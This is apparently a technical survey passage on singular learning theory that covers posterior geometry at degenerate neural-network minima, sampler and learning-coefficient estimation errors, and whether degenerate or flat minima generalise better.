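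Tests of this approach covered nine datasets and two tanh networks, one with three hidden neurons and one with three hidden layers of 16 neurons each. In 16 of 18 comparisons, one sample from each of 1,274 chains predicted test data at least as well as 1,274 samples from one chain. Most differences were small. The largest was on a yacht dataset, where the larger network's log predictive density was 3.31 with many chains and 0.15 with one. Symmetric copies compute the same functions, so missing them can't explain this gap. The single chain must have missed other functions or moved too slowly among similar ones. Using many chains takes far more computation, because each chain needs its own 1,024 warm-up steps.

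Wiese and colleagues also relabelled samples from the three-neuron network. Their algorithm removes the sign flips, then uses clustering to decide which neuron is which. A single mode remained on one dataset, so a local approximation would have been enough there, but three modes remained on another, and each corresponded to a different function.

Their result does not cover two kinds of non-identifiability. The first is rescaling in ReLU networks, which gives infinitely many equivalent settings. A standard normal prior gives (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) very different densities, so the assumption about the prior fails, although they suggest that similar reasoning applies. The second is the cross, whose flat directions remain after the copies are removed.

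### The cross as a probability distribution

To see what the posterior looks like for the zero target, take K = a²b² with a uniform prior on the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, and replace the training loss with its average. The posterior density is then proportional to exp(−na²b²). Integrating over a gives the density of b alone:

∫ exp(−na²b²) da = √(π/n) · erf(√n |b|) / |b|

The error function erf rises from 0 and is nearly 1 once its argument passes 2. The density of b is therefore proportional to 1/|b| for |b| above about n^(−½). Below that, erf is roughly proportional to |b| and cancels the factor 1/|b|, so the density levels off.

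Under a density of 1/|b|, every tenfold range of |b| gets the same probability. With 10,000 examples the shares are as follows.

| Range of \|b\| | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 90% | 41.2% |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 9% | 40.5% |
| below 0.01 | 1% | 18.3% |

Although a = 0 is a perfect solution for every value of b, the data favor small b because the arm gets wider towards the crossing. At b = 1, a can vary by only about 0.007, but at b = 0.01 the prior limits a more than the data do.

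For the tanh neuron with standard normal priors on both weights, the density of b is the prior density divided by √(1 + nE[tanh²(bx)]), which also falls like 1/|b| when |b| is small but above n^(−½). In a real training set, noise multiplies this density by about exp(½Z(b)²), where Z(b) is the roughly normal variable that caused the earlier problems with maximum likelihood. For small b, tanh(bx) is almost proportional to x, so Z(b) barely changes and the density keeps its 1/|b| shape.

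### Why Gaussian approximations fail

The Laplace approximation avoids sampling by fitting a normal distribution to the posterior, centered at its highest point, with the inverse of the Hessian there as the covariance. With a flat prior, this is impossible on the cross because the Hessian has no inverse.

With a standard normal prior, the Laplace approximation can be calculated but is still inaccurate. The posterior density, proportional to exp(−na²b²) times the prior, is highest at the origin. The loss has no curvature there, so all the curvature comes from the prior, and the Laplace approximation is the prior itself, whatever the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, the average of nK is 10,000 under the approximation and 0.41 under the true posterior.

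Noise in the training data moves the posterior's highest point slightly off the origin, to where the neuron fits a small spurious slope. The valley there is curved, but the normal distribution extends along a straight line. For a linear neuron with the same K, following that line changes the slope ab by 0.25 on average, whereas the posterior constrains the slope to within about 0.007.

Lau and colleagues criticise earlier studies that used the Laplace formula to compare flat and sharp minima. They accept that the formula works when the degeneracy is very mild, but not in general.

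Variational inference picks the member of a chosen family that is closest to the posterior, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The most common family is the factorised one, in which the weights are independent. For the cross with standard normal priors, the best independent distributions turn out to be normal, and both have variance v, where

2nv² + v = 1

For large n this gives v ≈ 1/√(2n). With 10,000 examples, the approximation gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.084, compared with 0.42 in the true posterior. It covers the area around the crossing but leaves out the arms, because a product of independent distributions can't represent that either weight may be large as long as the other is small. It also overestimates the free energy, at 4.46 instead of 3.44. Its estimate of average loss is much better, with nK at 0.50 instead of 0.41, so good predictions would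 not reveal the error in the weights.

For the one-neuron target, a factorised normal approximation fits only one of the mirror copies, which is harmless. But it makes the variance of a about 24 times too small, because it treats the weights as independent and so can't represent the nearly flat valley in which a rises as b falls.

### Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics

Samplers can draw from posteriors that no normal distribution fits. For large networks, the usual choice is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. Here w denotes the weights and w* the point where the chain starts. Each SGLD step has four parts.

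1. Draw a minibatch of m examples and compute the gradient g of its average loss at the current weights.
2. Form the drift nβg + γ(w − w*). The factor n turns an average into a sum over the dataset, β controls how strongly the data count, and γ pulls the chain back towards its start.
3. Subtract η/2 times the drift from w, where η is the step size.
4. Add to each weight an independent normal random number with variance η.

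With β = 1 and γ = 0, the chain's target distribution is the posterior under a flat prior. A smaller β flattens the posterior, which physicists call raising the temperature. The γ term acts like a normal prior centered at w*.

As η goes to zero, the steps approach a continuous process that has exactly the right long-run distribution. A finite η introduces an error, which is easy to calculate in a bowl. If the sampled density has curvature c in some direction, the chain's variance there is

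1 / (c(1 − ηc/4))

instead of 1/c. At ηc = 1 the variance is a third too high, and at ηc = 4 it becomes infinite. Minibatches add further noise, with a variance proportional to η² while the deliberate noise has variance η, so their effect disappears for small steps.

No single step size suits the whole cross. With K = a²b² and n = 10,000 examples, the curvature across the arm is 20,000 at b = 1, where the chain is stable for η below 0.0002, and 200 at b = 0.1, where it is stable for η below 0.02. At η = 0.0002, the chain takes about 5,000 steps to move a distance of 1 along the arm. At η = 0.02 it would take about 50, but each step at b = 1 would multiply a by −199. The number of steps needed grows in proportion to n.

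No fixed step size is safe if the weights are unbounded. On the diagonal a = b = r, the drift moves each weight by ηnr³. With the smaller step size above, this exceeds 2r when r > 1, so each step overshoots zero and lands farther away on the other side, and the chain diverges.

*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) shows that this problem is general. The known proofs that SGLD converges over the whole weight space require the gradient to grow at most linearly with the weights, or a similar condition. The paper proves that the loss of a deep linear network with N layers is almost always a polynomial of degree 2N, so these conditions hold only for a single layer. The linear neuron abx has a loss of degree four and is the smallest network that violates them. A tanh neuron also violates them, because the slope of its loss with respect to b grows like a².

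### Estimating the learning coefficient

SGLD can measure how degenerate a minimum is. The local learning coefficient λ describes how fast the volume of nearly optimal weights shrinks, and the average loss of a sampler that moves around the minimum depends on that volume. The estimator of Lau and colleagues is

λ̂ = nβ (average of Lₙ(w) over the samples − Lₙ(w*)),  with β = 1/log n

In a bowl, each direction with positive curvature adds exactly ½ to this quantity in expectation, and an exactly flat direction adds nothing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents the local learning coefficient as a measure of a network's effective complexity near a minimum, so the accuracy of the estimates matters.

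The temperature comes from *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*. The free energy equals the average of n times the expected loss over all values of β from 0 to 1, so at some β, n times the expected loss must equal the free energy exactly. Friel, McKeone and colleagues (2015) point out in *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* that finding this β is generally intractable, and practitioners use 1/log n instead. That choice reproduces the two leading terms of the free energy, nLₙ(w₀) and λ log n, but not the third, which contains the multiplicity m. Imai (2019), in *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, identified a further systematic error of constant size in the criterion, and correcting it reduced the bias in his experiments.

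The missing multiplicity matters for the cross, where m is 2. Its effect on λ̂ can be calculated exactly for K = a²b² with the uniform prior on the square. Write ν for nβ, leave out γ, and let

I(ν) = ∫∫ exp(−νa²b²) da db

Differentiating log I with respect to ν gives minus the average of K. The expected estimate ν · E[K] is therefore the rate at which −log I grows with log ν. The integral over a is the one from the density of b, with ν in place of n. Integrating the result over b gives

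I(ν) = √(π/ν) · (log ν + 1.96)

up to an error that is negligible for large ν. The constant 1.96 is Euler's constant, 0.577, plus 2 log 2. Taking the logarithm and differentiating,

E[λ̂] = ½ − 1/(log(nβ) + 1.96)

| Examples n | Expected estimate | True λ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 10⁶ | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 10⁹ | 0.45 | 0.50 |

A perfect sampler would give these answers. Bringing the expected estimate within 0.01 of λ takes more than 10⁴⁴ examples. The estimator measures the effective complexity at a finite sample size, which is n/log n instead of n because of the temperature. More generally, a multiplicity of m lowers the estimate by roughly (m − 1)/log(nβ).

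The estimate has random error as well as bias. At a bowl-shaped minimum, nβK has variance λ, so averaging T independent samples gives a standard error of √(λ/T). With λ = ½ and a thousand independent samples, this is 0.02, less than a third of the bias at a million examples. Successive SGLD samples are strongly correlated, so getting a thousand independent ones may require a very long chain. The training data add another error, which shrinks only like 1/√(log n) according to Lau and colleagues' expansion.

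### Keeping the chain local

The pull γ determines how local the sampling is. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) chooses γ so that the chain covers the volume around the minimum without reaching other minima nearby. When the minima form a cross, no boundary separates a minimum from its neighbors, because the arms and the crossing form one connected set.

In this example, K = a²b² on the whole plane, with n = 10⁶ and β = 1/log n, so only γ confines the chain. The expected estimates at two starting points are as follows.

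| Start (a, b) | γ = 1 | γ = 100 | True local λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), on an arm | 0.431 | 0.500 | ½ |
| (0, 0), the crossing | 0.425 | 0.278 | ½ |

At γ = 1, the chain that starts on the arm moves as far as the crossing, and the two estimates are almost the same. At γ = 100, it stays on the arm, where m is 1, and the estimate is right. At the crossing, γ = 100 holds both weights so close to zero that the loss hardly differs from its value at the center, and the estimate is too low by nearly half of λ. A setting of γ that works on one part of the zero-loss set can therefore fail on another.

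A chain that gets stuck can give an estimate closer to λ than a perfect sampler would. If a chain starts on the arm with γ = 1 but moves too slowly to reach the crossing, its estimate will be about 0.50, compared with 0.431 for a perfect sampler.

Lau and colleagues conjecture that the estimator still converges to λ when the pull γ replaces a hard boundary, under suitable conditions on γ, but they haven't proved it. They also start the chain at weights trained on the same data that the estimator uses, though this had no visible ill effect in their experiments.

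*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) measures the volume around the trained weights directly. Its method limits how much the predictions may change instead of how much the loss may rise, so it can be used far from a minimum and needs no pull towards the center. It gets a reasonable estimate from a few samples, while SGLD needs many passes through the data to converge. The drawback is that the volume, unlike λ, depends on the scale of the weights.

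### Benchmarks where the answer is known

Outside small examples, researchers can rarely compare λ̂ with the true value. Deep linear networks are the main exception, because algebraic results give their learning coefficients exactly. Lau and colleagues tested their estimator on deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, and its estimates followed the theoretical values closely. But they compared the estimate at each point with the smallest coefficient in the network's zero-loss set, which is only a lower bound on the coefficient at that point.

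Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark removes this ambiguity by building solutions whose local coefficient is known. They start with simple matrices of zeros and ones and then apply random invertible changes of coordinates between the layers. This is a symmetry of the linear network, so it changes the weights but not λ. They use two types of solution:

- "Special" solutions are the most degenerate ones in the network, where many pieces of the zero-loss set cross. A formula gives λ even for networks with 100 million weights.
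- "Generic" solutions are arbitrary perfect solutions and usually less degenerate. Finding their λ requires a series of integer optimisation problems, which limits the networks to about 10,000 weights.

The experiments compared plain SGLD with four variants. RMSPropSGLD divides each weight's step size by a running average of the size of its gradient, so weights with large gradients take smaller steps. AdamSGLD does the same and also averages the gradient over time. SGHMC and SGNHT give the chain momentum and friction. Each run took 50,000 steps with a million examples, minibatches of 500, γ = 1 and β = 1/log n, and the estimate used only the last tenth of the steps.

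At special solutions, every sampler had an average error close to zero at some step size, but RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD were accurate over a wider range of step sizes. They also varied less from network to network and more often ranked networks correctly by λ. At the step sizes where plain SGLD was most accurate, a significant fraction of its runs broke down numerically. The advantage of the two adaptive samplers was less clear at 100,000 weights, and it was smaller at 100 million than at 10 million.

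The comparison of special with generic solutions gave a less tidy result.

| Sampler | Special solutions | Generic solutions |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | too low, more variable | accurate |
| RMSPropSGLD, AdamSGLD | slightly too high | consistently too high, little variation |
| SGHMC, SGNHT | accurate, more variable | accurate |

In these smaller networks the two samplers with momentum did best overall. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the overestimates of the adaptive samplers. The step-size error may be one cause, since it makes the chain spread too widely in steep directions and so raises the average loss. Another possible cause is that a step size which depends on the weights changes the distribution the chain samples unless the update includes a correction, and their pseudocode has none.

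The benchmark also tests the estimator and the sampler together, so some of SGLD's shortfall at special solutions may come from the estimator rather than the sampling. These solutions have a multiplicity above 1, and for the cross, with the same n, β and γ, a perfect sampler would give 0.425 instead of 0.5. The effect should be a smaller fraction of λ in the benchmark networks, where λ is much larger than ½. The estimator can't explain the whole shortfall, because the adaptive samplers use the same one and their results aren't too low.

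When comparing special and generic solutions, Hitchcock and Hoogland also chose the step size that gave the most accurate results on average, which is possible only when λ is known. For real networks they recommend RMSPropSGLD, partly because its failures are easy to notice. When the step size is too large, its estimates jump to many times the theoretical maximum of d/2, or the run breaks down. AdamSGLD gets worse gradually, with no clear warning. They found the same advantage over plain SGLD in a small language model with four attention layers, where RMSPropSGLD gave consistent curves of λ̂ over training across a range of step sizes. This is evidence that the estimates are stable, but their accuracy can't be checked because the true values are unknown.

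Why these samplers work remains an open problem. The global convergence theorems don't apply to deep linear networks, and the theorem behind the estimator assumes a bounded region, but the pull γ doesn't impose one. Hitchcock and Hoogland think the answer depends on which part of the weight space a chain effectively explores during its run.

The benchmark's deep linear networks also leave out the kinds of flatness that make λ smaller than half the local codimension. The local codimension is the number of weights minus the dimension of the zero-loss set near the point. In deep linear networks, λ always equals half of it, but in other networks half the codimension is only an upper bound on λ. For example, for two tanh neurons with the zero target, half the codimension is 1 but λ is 2/3.

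## Whether degenerate minima generalise better

A degenerate minimum lowers the free energy, which measures how well a model accounts for its training data. Degeneracy usually improves predictions on new data if they are averaged over the posterior, but it can worsen them if they use only the best-fitting weights.

### The λ/n law

A Bayesian prediction averages the model's predicted distribution of y over the posterior. Its excess error is its log loss on new examples minus that of the true distribution. Watanabe proved that the expected excess error is λ/n, plus terms that shrink faster than 1/n.

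The law is closely related to the free energy. The probability that a Bayesian model assigns to the next example is the marginal likelihood with that example divided by the marginal likelihood without it. The expected log loss is therefore the expected rise in free energy from adding one example. The part of the free energy that measures complexity grows like λ log n, and λ log(n + 1) − λ log n is about λ/n. (This is only a sketch, because the terms left out of the expansion could also change with n.)

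For the tanh neuron a tanh(bx) and a thousand examples, the law gives the following errors.

| Target | λ | Excess error | At n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonzero, as for any regular model with two parameters | 1 | 1/n | 0.0010 |
| Zero | ½ | 1/(2n) | 0.0005 |

The multiplicity of 2 at the zero target should lower the error a little further, by about 1/(n log n), to 0.00036 here. With 100 inputs, the neuron has 101 weights. A regular model of that size would have an error of 0.0505, but the neuron's error on the zero target is still about 0.0005.

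### Why averaging helps

The reason is easier to see in a simplified neuron that outputs a·e(x), where e is one of J uncorrelated shapes, each with a mean square of 1. Suppose the true function is zero. In a sample of n examples, the noise still correlates with each shape by chance. The least-squares value of a for shape k is g_k/√n, where g_k is roughly a standard normal variable. This value lowers the summed training loss nLₙ by ½g_k².

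Maximum likelihood picks the shape with the largest g_k². The true function is zero, so the whole fit is error, and the excess error is this largest g_k² divided by 2n.

The posterior gives shape k a probability p_k proportional to exp(½g_k²), if the prior treats the shapes alike. The averaged output then contains shape k with the coefficient p_k g_k/√n, and the excess error is

(p₁²g₁² + … + p_J²g_J²)/(2n)

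Spreading the probability over many shapes makes this sum smaller, because the probabilities are squared. Favoring the shapes that fit the noise makes it larger. These effects cancel exactly on average, and the algebra in Watanabe and Amari's *The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine* (2002) gives an expected sum of 1 for any number of shapes.

| Shapes J | Bayesian error × 2n | Maximum-likelihood error × 2n |
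|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 1 | 7.7 |
| 10,000 | 1 | about 16 |

So a Bayesian's error is no larger when choosing among 10,000 shapes than when fitting one shape known in advance. In a regular model, Bayesian averaging has no such advantage over using the best fit. The posterior is a narrow bell around the best fit, so averaging over it gives nearly the same predictions, and both methods have an error of d/(2n).

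### The largest of many noise directions

The tanh neuron has infinitely many shapes, one for each value of b, but they are strongly correlated. Even the two extremes, a straight line and a step, have a correlation of 0.80 when the inputs are normally distributed. Choosing among the shapes therefore gives maximum likelihood little extra room to fit noise. When the inputs are 1 and 2 equally often and the target is zero, projecting the noise onto the double wedge of functions that the neuron can compute gives a maximum likelihood error of about 0.60/n. This is worse than the Bayesian 0.50/n but better than the 1/n of a regular model with two parameters, so degeneracy does no harm in the smallest network with either method.

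Biases change this, because a neuron with a bias can have its step anywhere. Fukumizu (2003), in *Likelihood Ratio of Unidentifiable Models and Multilayer Neural Networks*, studies tanh networks with biases and no limit on the size of the weights. Near the true function, he treats the model as a collection of one-parameter models that start at that function and move away from it in different directions. The gain in fit along one direction is half the square of a roughly normal variable, provided the variable is positive. The gain of the whole model is the largest of these gains. A collection of normal variables like this, with one for each direction, is called a Gaussian field.

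The size of the maximum depends on how many nearly uncorrelated directions the network has. Fukumizu proves that the gain eventually exceeds any fixed bound if some of these directions are zero on almost all inputs. One superfluous neuron is enough, because it can form a step that is nonzero only on the lowest 1% of inputs, or only on the lowest 0.01%. Scaled to a mean square of 1, these two steps have heights of 10 and 100, and their correlation is only 0.1. Moving the step farther out produces more directions that are nearly uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

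The gain from a single spare neuron may still grow very slowly with the number of examples, n. Fukumizu cites a 1996 result by Hayasaka and colleagues for one neuron with a hard step and a zero target, where the gain grows like log log n. A rough count gives the same rate. Steps that cover a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on of the inputs are fairly distinct, and n examples allow about log n of them. If the gain from each step behaves like the square of a standard normal variable, the largest of these gains is around 2 log log n.

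Two spare neurons can fit much more noise. The difference between two steps is a bump, and bumps on separate intervals are uncorrelated because they don't overlap. Fukumizu lets the number of intervals grow as a small power of n, so the maximum over that many squared variables grows in proportion to log n. He concludes that the gain in fit is at least a constant times log n, with a probability that doesn't vanish as n grows. AIC's penalty for two such neurons is fixed at 6, one for each weight and bias, so with enough data the gain from fitting noise can exceed it.

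"Enough data" may mean a very large dataset. The proof requires the number of intervals to stay below about n^(1/11), which is 3.5 for a million examples. The true number of usable intervals is probably far larger, but the theorem establishes only a growth rate, so it doesn't give the size of the effect in any real dataset.

The growth also depends on unlimited weights, because narrow bumps need steep steps. Rynkiewicz (2010), in *Asymptotic law of likelihood ratio for multilayer perceptron models*, limits the size of the weights and finds that the gain no longer grows with n. It converges to the largest squared value of a Gaussian field whose directions are similar enough for the maximum to stay finite. Limiting the steepness of the steps limits how many separate bumps fit into the range of the inputs. Weight decay also discourages steep steps, though it sets no hard limit.

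Rynkiewicz uses this result to derive a rule for choosing the number of neurons. If the penalty per neuron grows with n, but more slowly than n, the probability of selecting the correct number approaches 1 as n increases. BIC satisfies this condition, but AIC does not. BIC can therefore lead to the right size even though its derivation fails for these networks and its estimate of their free energy is wrong.

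Rynkiewicz also keeps every output weight and every input weight vector away from zero. A superfluous neuron therefore can't be switched off and can only duplicate another one, so his theorem doesn't cover the zero target of the one-neuron network.

### Targets close to the degenerate set

Real targets are rarely exactly zero, so it matters what happens when the truth is merely close to a function with degenerate weights. Watanabe and Amari answer this for a model that computes

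a(b₁e₁(x) + … + b_N e_N(x))

where the eⱼ are fixed uncorrelated functions with a mean square of 1. It has one outer weight a and N inner weights b, like a linear neuron with N inputs. Ordinary regression on the same functions has N coefficients wⱼ = abⱼ and an error of N/(2n).

For any fixed nonzero target, enough data would put the model in the regular case. Watanabe and Amari therefore shrink the target as the sample size n grows, keeping its root mean square at D/√n for a fixed number D, so that it stays about equally hard to distinguish from zero. Each regression coefficient has a standard error of 1/√n, so D is the strength of the signal in standard errors. With 10,000 examples, a D of 2.8 means a root mean square of 0.028.

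At D = 0 the Bayesian error is 1/(2n), and as D grows it approaches N/(2n), the error of ordinary regression. How the error changes between these limits depends on N.

| Inner weights N | Where the neuron does worse than regression |
|---|---|
| 2 | D above 2.8 |
| 3 | D between 3.8 and 6.8 |
| 4 or more | nowhere |

Watanabe and Amari computed the curves numerically for N from 2 to 6. For large D they also derived the approximation

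error ≈ (N − (N − 1)(N − 3)/D²)/(2n)

which falls below N/(2n) for every N above 3. The losses can be small. With two inner weights and D = 5, the formula puts the neuron's error about 2% above that of regression. With ten inner weights, the error is 90% lower at D = 0 and still about 6% lower at D = 10.

The pattern comes from the prior that the model implies for its coefficients w. If the prior spreads b evenly over directions, its density near w = 0 is proportional to 1/‖w‖^(N−1). This strongly favors small coefficients and pulls the estimates towards zero, an effect called shrinkage. Shrinkage reduces random error but introduces bias when the true coefficients aren't zero. With many coefficients, there is enough random error to remove that shrinkage helps at every D. With two, there is less, and the bias outweighs the reduction in random error when D exceeds 2.8.

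The model with the lowest free energy also doesn't always have the lowest error here. When N = 2 and D = 2, predicting zero gives an error of D²/(2n) = 4/(2n), while the neuron's error is below 2/(2n). For large n, the model that always predicts zero nevertheless has the lower free energy.

Training error also predicts test error poorly near the degenerate set, because the symmetry between the two that AIC relies on breaks down there. For N = 10 and D = 10, Watanabe and Amari's approximations give a training loss that is 9.19/(2n) too low and a test loss that is 9.37/(2n) too high. Adding the usual AIC correction of 20/(2n) to the training loss would predict a test loss that is 10.81/(2n) too high, about 15% more than the actual excess.

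### Flat minima and rescaled weights

Researchers had linked flatness to generalisation long before λ was in common use. They usually claim that a network generalises well if its loss stays low when its weights change slightly. They measure sharpness by the Hessian's largest eigenvalue or trace, or by how much the loss rises within a small ball around the trained weights.

For the linear neuron abx with the target x and inputs scaled so that E[x²] = 1, the trace of the Hessian at a solution is a² + b². It is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). Both solutions compute the same function and have the same test error, so the trace can't determine that error.

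*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) argues that sharp minima can generalise because the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the network's function. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) gives a bound showing that solutions of deep linear networks can also be arbitrarily sharp if one of the weight matrices is small enough.

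A tanh neuron has no rescaling symmetry, but Dinh and colleagues also point out that a change of coordinates can alter the curvature at a minimum without changing the network's predictions. If a programmer stores b/10 instead of b, the curvature in that direction is 100 times higher.

The learning coefficient λ avoids both problems. It is ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), and it stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates.

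Other work has corrected the sharpness measure itself. Adaptive sharpness, proposed in 2021, perturbs each weight in proportion to its size. If both weights of the linear neuron grow by 1%, the loss rises by 0.0002 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). If both grow by 0.01 instead, the loss rises by 0.0002 at (1, 1) and by 0.0051 at (10, 0.1).

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested several forms of adaptive sharpness on image and language models, including models trained from scratch and fine-tuned models. Even with this correction, sharpness did not correlate well with test error. It correlated instead with training settings such as the learning rate, which improved generalisation in some cases and worsened it in others. On data from a different distribution, sharper minima often had lower error.

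Another family of measures uses the Fisher information matrix to define distance, so that a step counts as large only if it changes the predictions. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) reviews these measures and develops one for stochastic gradient descent. A simple version divides the curvature in each direction by the Fisher information there. At a perfect solution the Hessian equals the Fisher information matrix, so the ratio is 1 in every direction that affects the predictions to first order. The sum of the ratios is therefore the number of those directions, which is the rank of the Hessian. Removing the arbitrary scale in this way leaves little of sharpness at a perfect solution except this count of effective parameters. Half the rank is a lower bound on λ, and often equal to it.

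*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) starts from the entropy of the Hessian's normalised eigenvalues, which measures how evenly the curvature is spread over directions. The paper reports a strong correlation with generalisation, and treats invariance under rescaling as necessary but not sufficient for such a measure. Normalisation removes a factor common to every eigenvalue, but it may not remove the effect of rescaling a single neuron. For example, if two separate linear neurons each have weights (1, 1) and a target of slope 1, the Hessian's two positive eigenvalues are both 2, so each is half the total. Rescaling one neuron's weights to (10, 0.1) leaves the network's function unchanged but changes the shares to 98% and 2%. If normalising means dividing by the sum, the entropy changes too.

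Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, tested sixteen pairs of measures, each combining one of sharpness with one of complexity. Well-chosen pairs explained much of the variation in generalisation across a range of settings. The result depended substantially on the size of the perturbation used to measure sharpness, and some failures remained. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether better measurements would remove those failures or whether a third factor is missing.

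Flatness may also be useful in training without explaining generalisation. According to the review in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness*, sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss, has improved test accuracy on many networks. The method measures distance in ordinary weight coordinates, which the argument of Dinh and colleagues shows to be arbitrary. But improving the weights that training reaches from ordinary starting points is easier than ranking all weights correctly, because those weights are rarely as lopsided as (10, 0.1).

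### Explanation or restatement

The blog post *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* attributes the success of neural networks to singularities. The λ/n law seems to support this, since lower λ means lower error, but one can accept the law and still doubt that degeneracy explains anything.

The doubt arises because Bayesian predictions depend on the weights only through the functions they compute, so a prior over weights is also a prior over functions. The volume V(ε) that defines λ is the prior probability of drawing a function whose excess loss is below ε. A low λ means that the prior puts a lot of probability close to the target, and any Bayesian model with such a prior learns quickly. On this view, "degenerate minima generalise better" means only that some functions occupy more of the weight space and are therefore easier to learn.

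This restatement is exact for the linear neuron. The neuron computes the same functions as ordinary regression, so if we give the regression coefficients the prior implied by the neuron's weights, the two models make the same predictions on every dataset, even though only the neuron has degenerate weights. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) makes a similar point about loss surfaces, where part of the degeneracy comes from how the weights represent a function rather than from the function itself.

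The prior can also cancel the benefit of degeneracy. With Jeffreys' prior, the neuron has the same cross of flat directions, but λ at the zero target is 1, so its Bayesian error is 1/n, the same as for a regular model.

Defenders of the theory have a good answer to the charge that it is empty. The prior over functions comes from the architecture rather than being chosen directly, and for most networks nobody can write it down. The geometry of the degenerate weights makes it possible to calculate how much probability lies near a given target, as in the result that a hundred tanh neurons behave like ten parameters at the zero function. Without that calculation, the claim that simple functions occupy more weight space doesn't establish which functions are simple for a given network or how much they reduce error.

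The equivalence with regression is also specific to linear neurons. Their functions fill a flat space, so the singularity is only in the weights. The functions of a tanh neuron form a cone with its tip at the zero function, and no change of coordinates removes the tip. The tanh neuron's degeneracy is therefore partly a property of its functions, though its Bayesian predictions still depend only on the prior over those functions.

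That answer doesn't establish the claim in the blog post's title. A network generalises well on real tasks only if its prior is concentrated near the functions that occur in practice. The λ/n law takes the target function as given, so it can't show that this condition holds. In an example constructed by Lau and colleagues, a random lookup table has a far lower λ than the identity function, which shows that degeneracy alone doesn't favour sensible functions. The law would correctly predict fast learning if the target were that lookup table, but the table's low λ wouldn't help if the target were the identity.

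There are also two reasons not to apply the law directly to trained networks. First, the law describes an average over the posterior, while training produces one setting of the weights, and Fukumizu's result shows that the best single fit can behave in the opposite way. Second, λ describes the limit of infinite data, which Vaintrob argues wide networks cannot reach.

The dispute is therefore mostly about what counts as an explanation. Degeneracy explains why a Bayesian network can learn some targets from far fewer examples than its parameter count suggests. Explaining why those targets resemble real tasks requires knowing about the tasks as well as the network.

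### Networks without symmetries

An experiment could in principle settle how much symmetry matters by removing it and checking whether the network performs worse. For sign flips and swaps of neurons, the theory predicts that exact Bayesian predictions would not change, because these symmetries only copy minima and removing the copies leaves λ unchanged.

Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, built networks with fewer parameter symmetries. In their main design, they fix some of each neuron's input weights at random constants and train the rest. Every neuron has a different pattern of fixed weights, so swapping two neurons no longer preserves the function. They believe this also removes rescaling symmetry, but they prove it only for swaps. The constants have to be large, typically with a standard deviation of 1, compared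 with about 0.03 for the trained weights. A second design, which replaces the activation function with one that mixes the neurons through a fixed random matrix, was less effective.

The clearest effect was on the paths between separately trained networks. Lim and colleagues averaged the weights of two networks and measured how much the averaged network's test loss exceeded the pair's mean loss. For comparison, they used Git Re-Basin, which reorders the neurons of one standard network to match the other's.

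| Network and data | Standard | Standard, reordered | Some weights fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.29 | 2.04 | 0.93 |
| ResNet eight times as wide, CIFAR-10 | 2.64 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| Graph network, citation data | 1.48 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

Along the straight line from the starting weights to the trained ones, the loss also never rose in any of the 300 asymmetric ResNets, but it rose at some point in about 74% of the standard ones.

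These facts describe the loss surface, not test error. The most relevant experiment on test error used Bayesian networks trained by variational inference with a normal distribution.

| Network and data | Standard accuracy | Some weights fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 8-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 56.4% | 57.1% |
| 16-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 13.5% | 55.2% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 82.0% | 81.9% |
| ResNet110, CIFAR-10 | 75.7% | 77.4% |
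| ResNet20 with batch normalisation, CIFAR-100 | 56.8% | 58.4% |

The differences are two percentage points or less, except for the 16-layer network, which failed to train rather than to generalise. It had learned almost nothing, since its training loss was 2.29 and giving all ten classes the same probability would give 2.30. Fixed weights may have helped simply because they carry a signal through all the layers from the start.

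Lim and colleagues attribute the general improvement to the posterior having fewer modes, since the normal distribution that approximates it has only one. But the approximation's predictions don't suffer when it misses equivalent modes. The extra modes could therefore do harm only during training, if the approximation spreads over several before settling on one.

The asymmetric networks also had a smaller gap between training and test performance in some experiments, and sometimes took longer to train. Removing symmetry may not explain the smaller gap, because fixing weights also leaves fewer of them to train. In the one-neuron network, for example, fixing a at 1 leaves tanh(bx), which has no sign flip and no cross of degenerate weights, but also has only one parameter. For a target that this network can compute, such as tanh(2x), the Bayesian error falls from 1/n to 1/(2n), entirely because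 there is one parameter fewer. For the target 2 tanh(x/2), the network can no longer fit the data well. Requiring a to be positive is a better test of the effect of symmetry, since it removes only the sign flip and doesn't change the predictions.

Removing exact symmetries may not remove much degeneracy in practice. Zhao and colleagues expect removing them to eliminate degenerate directions and make the loss surface more convex, but Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Structural Symmetries* that approximate symmetries can take their place. For instance, if a neuron receives no input from one pixel of an image, it can often recover that pixel's value from correlated neighboring pixels. Two neurons with different missing inputs can then still swap roles on real data, although no exact symmetry connects them.

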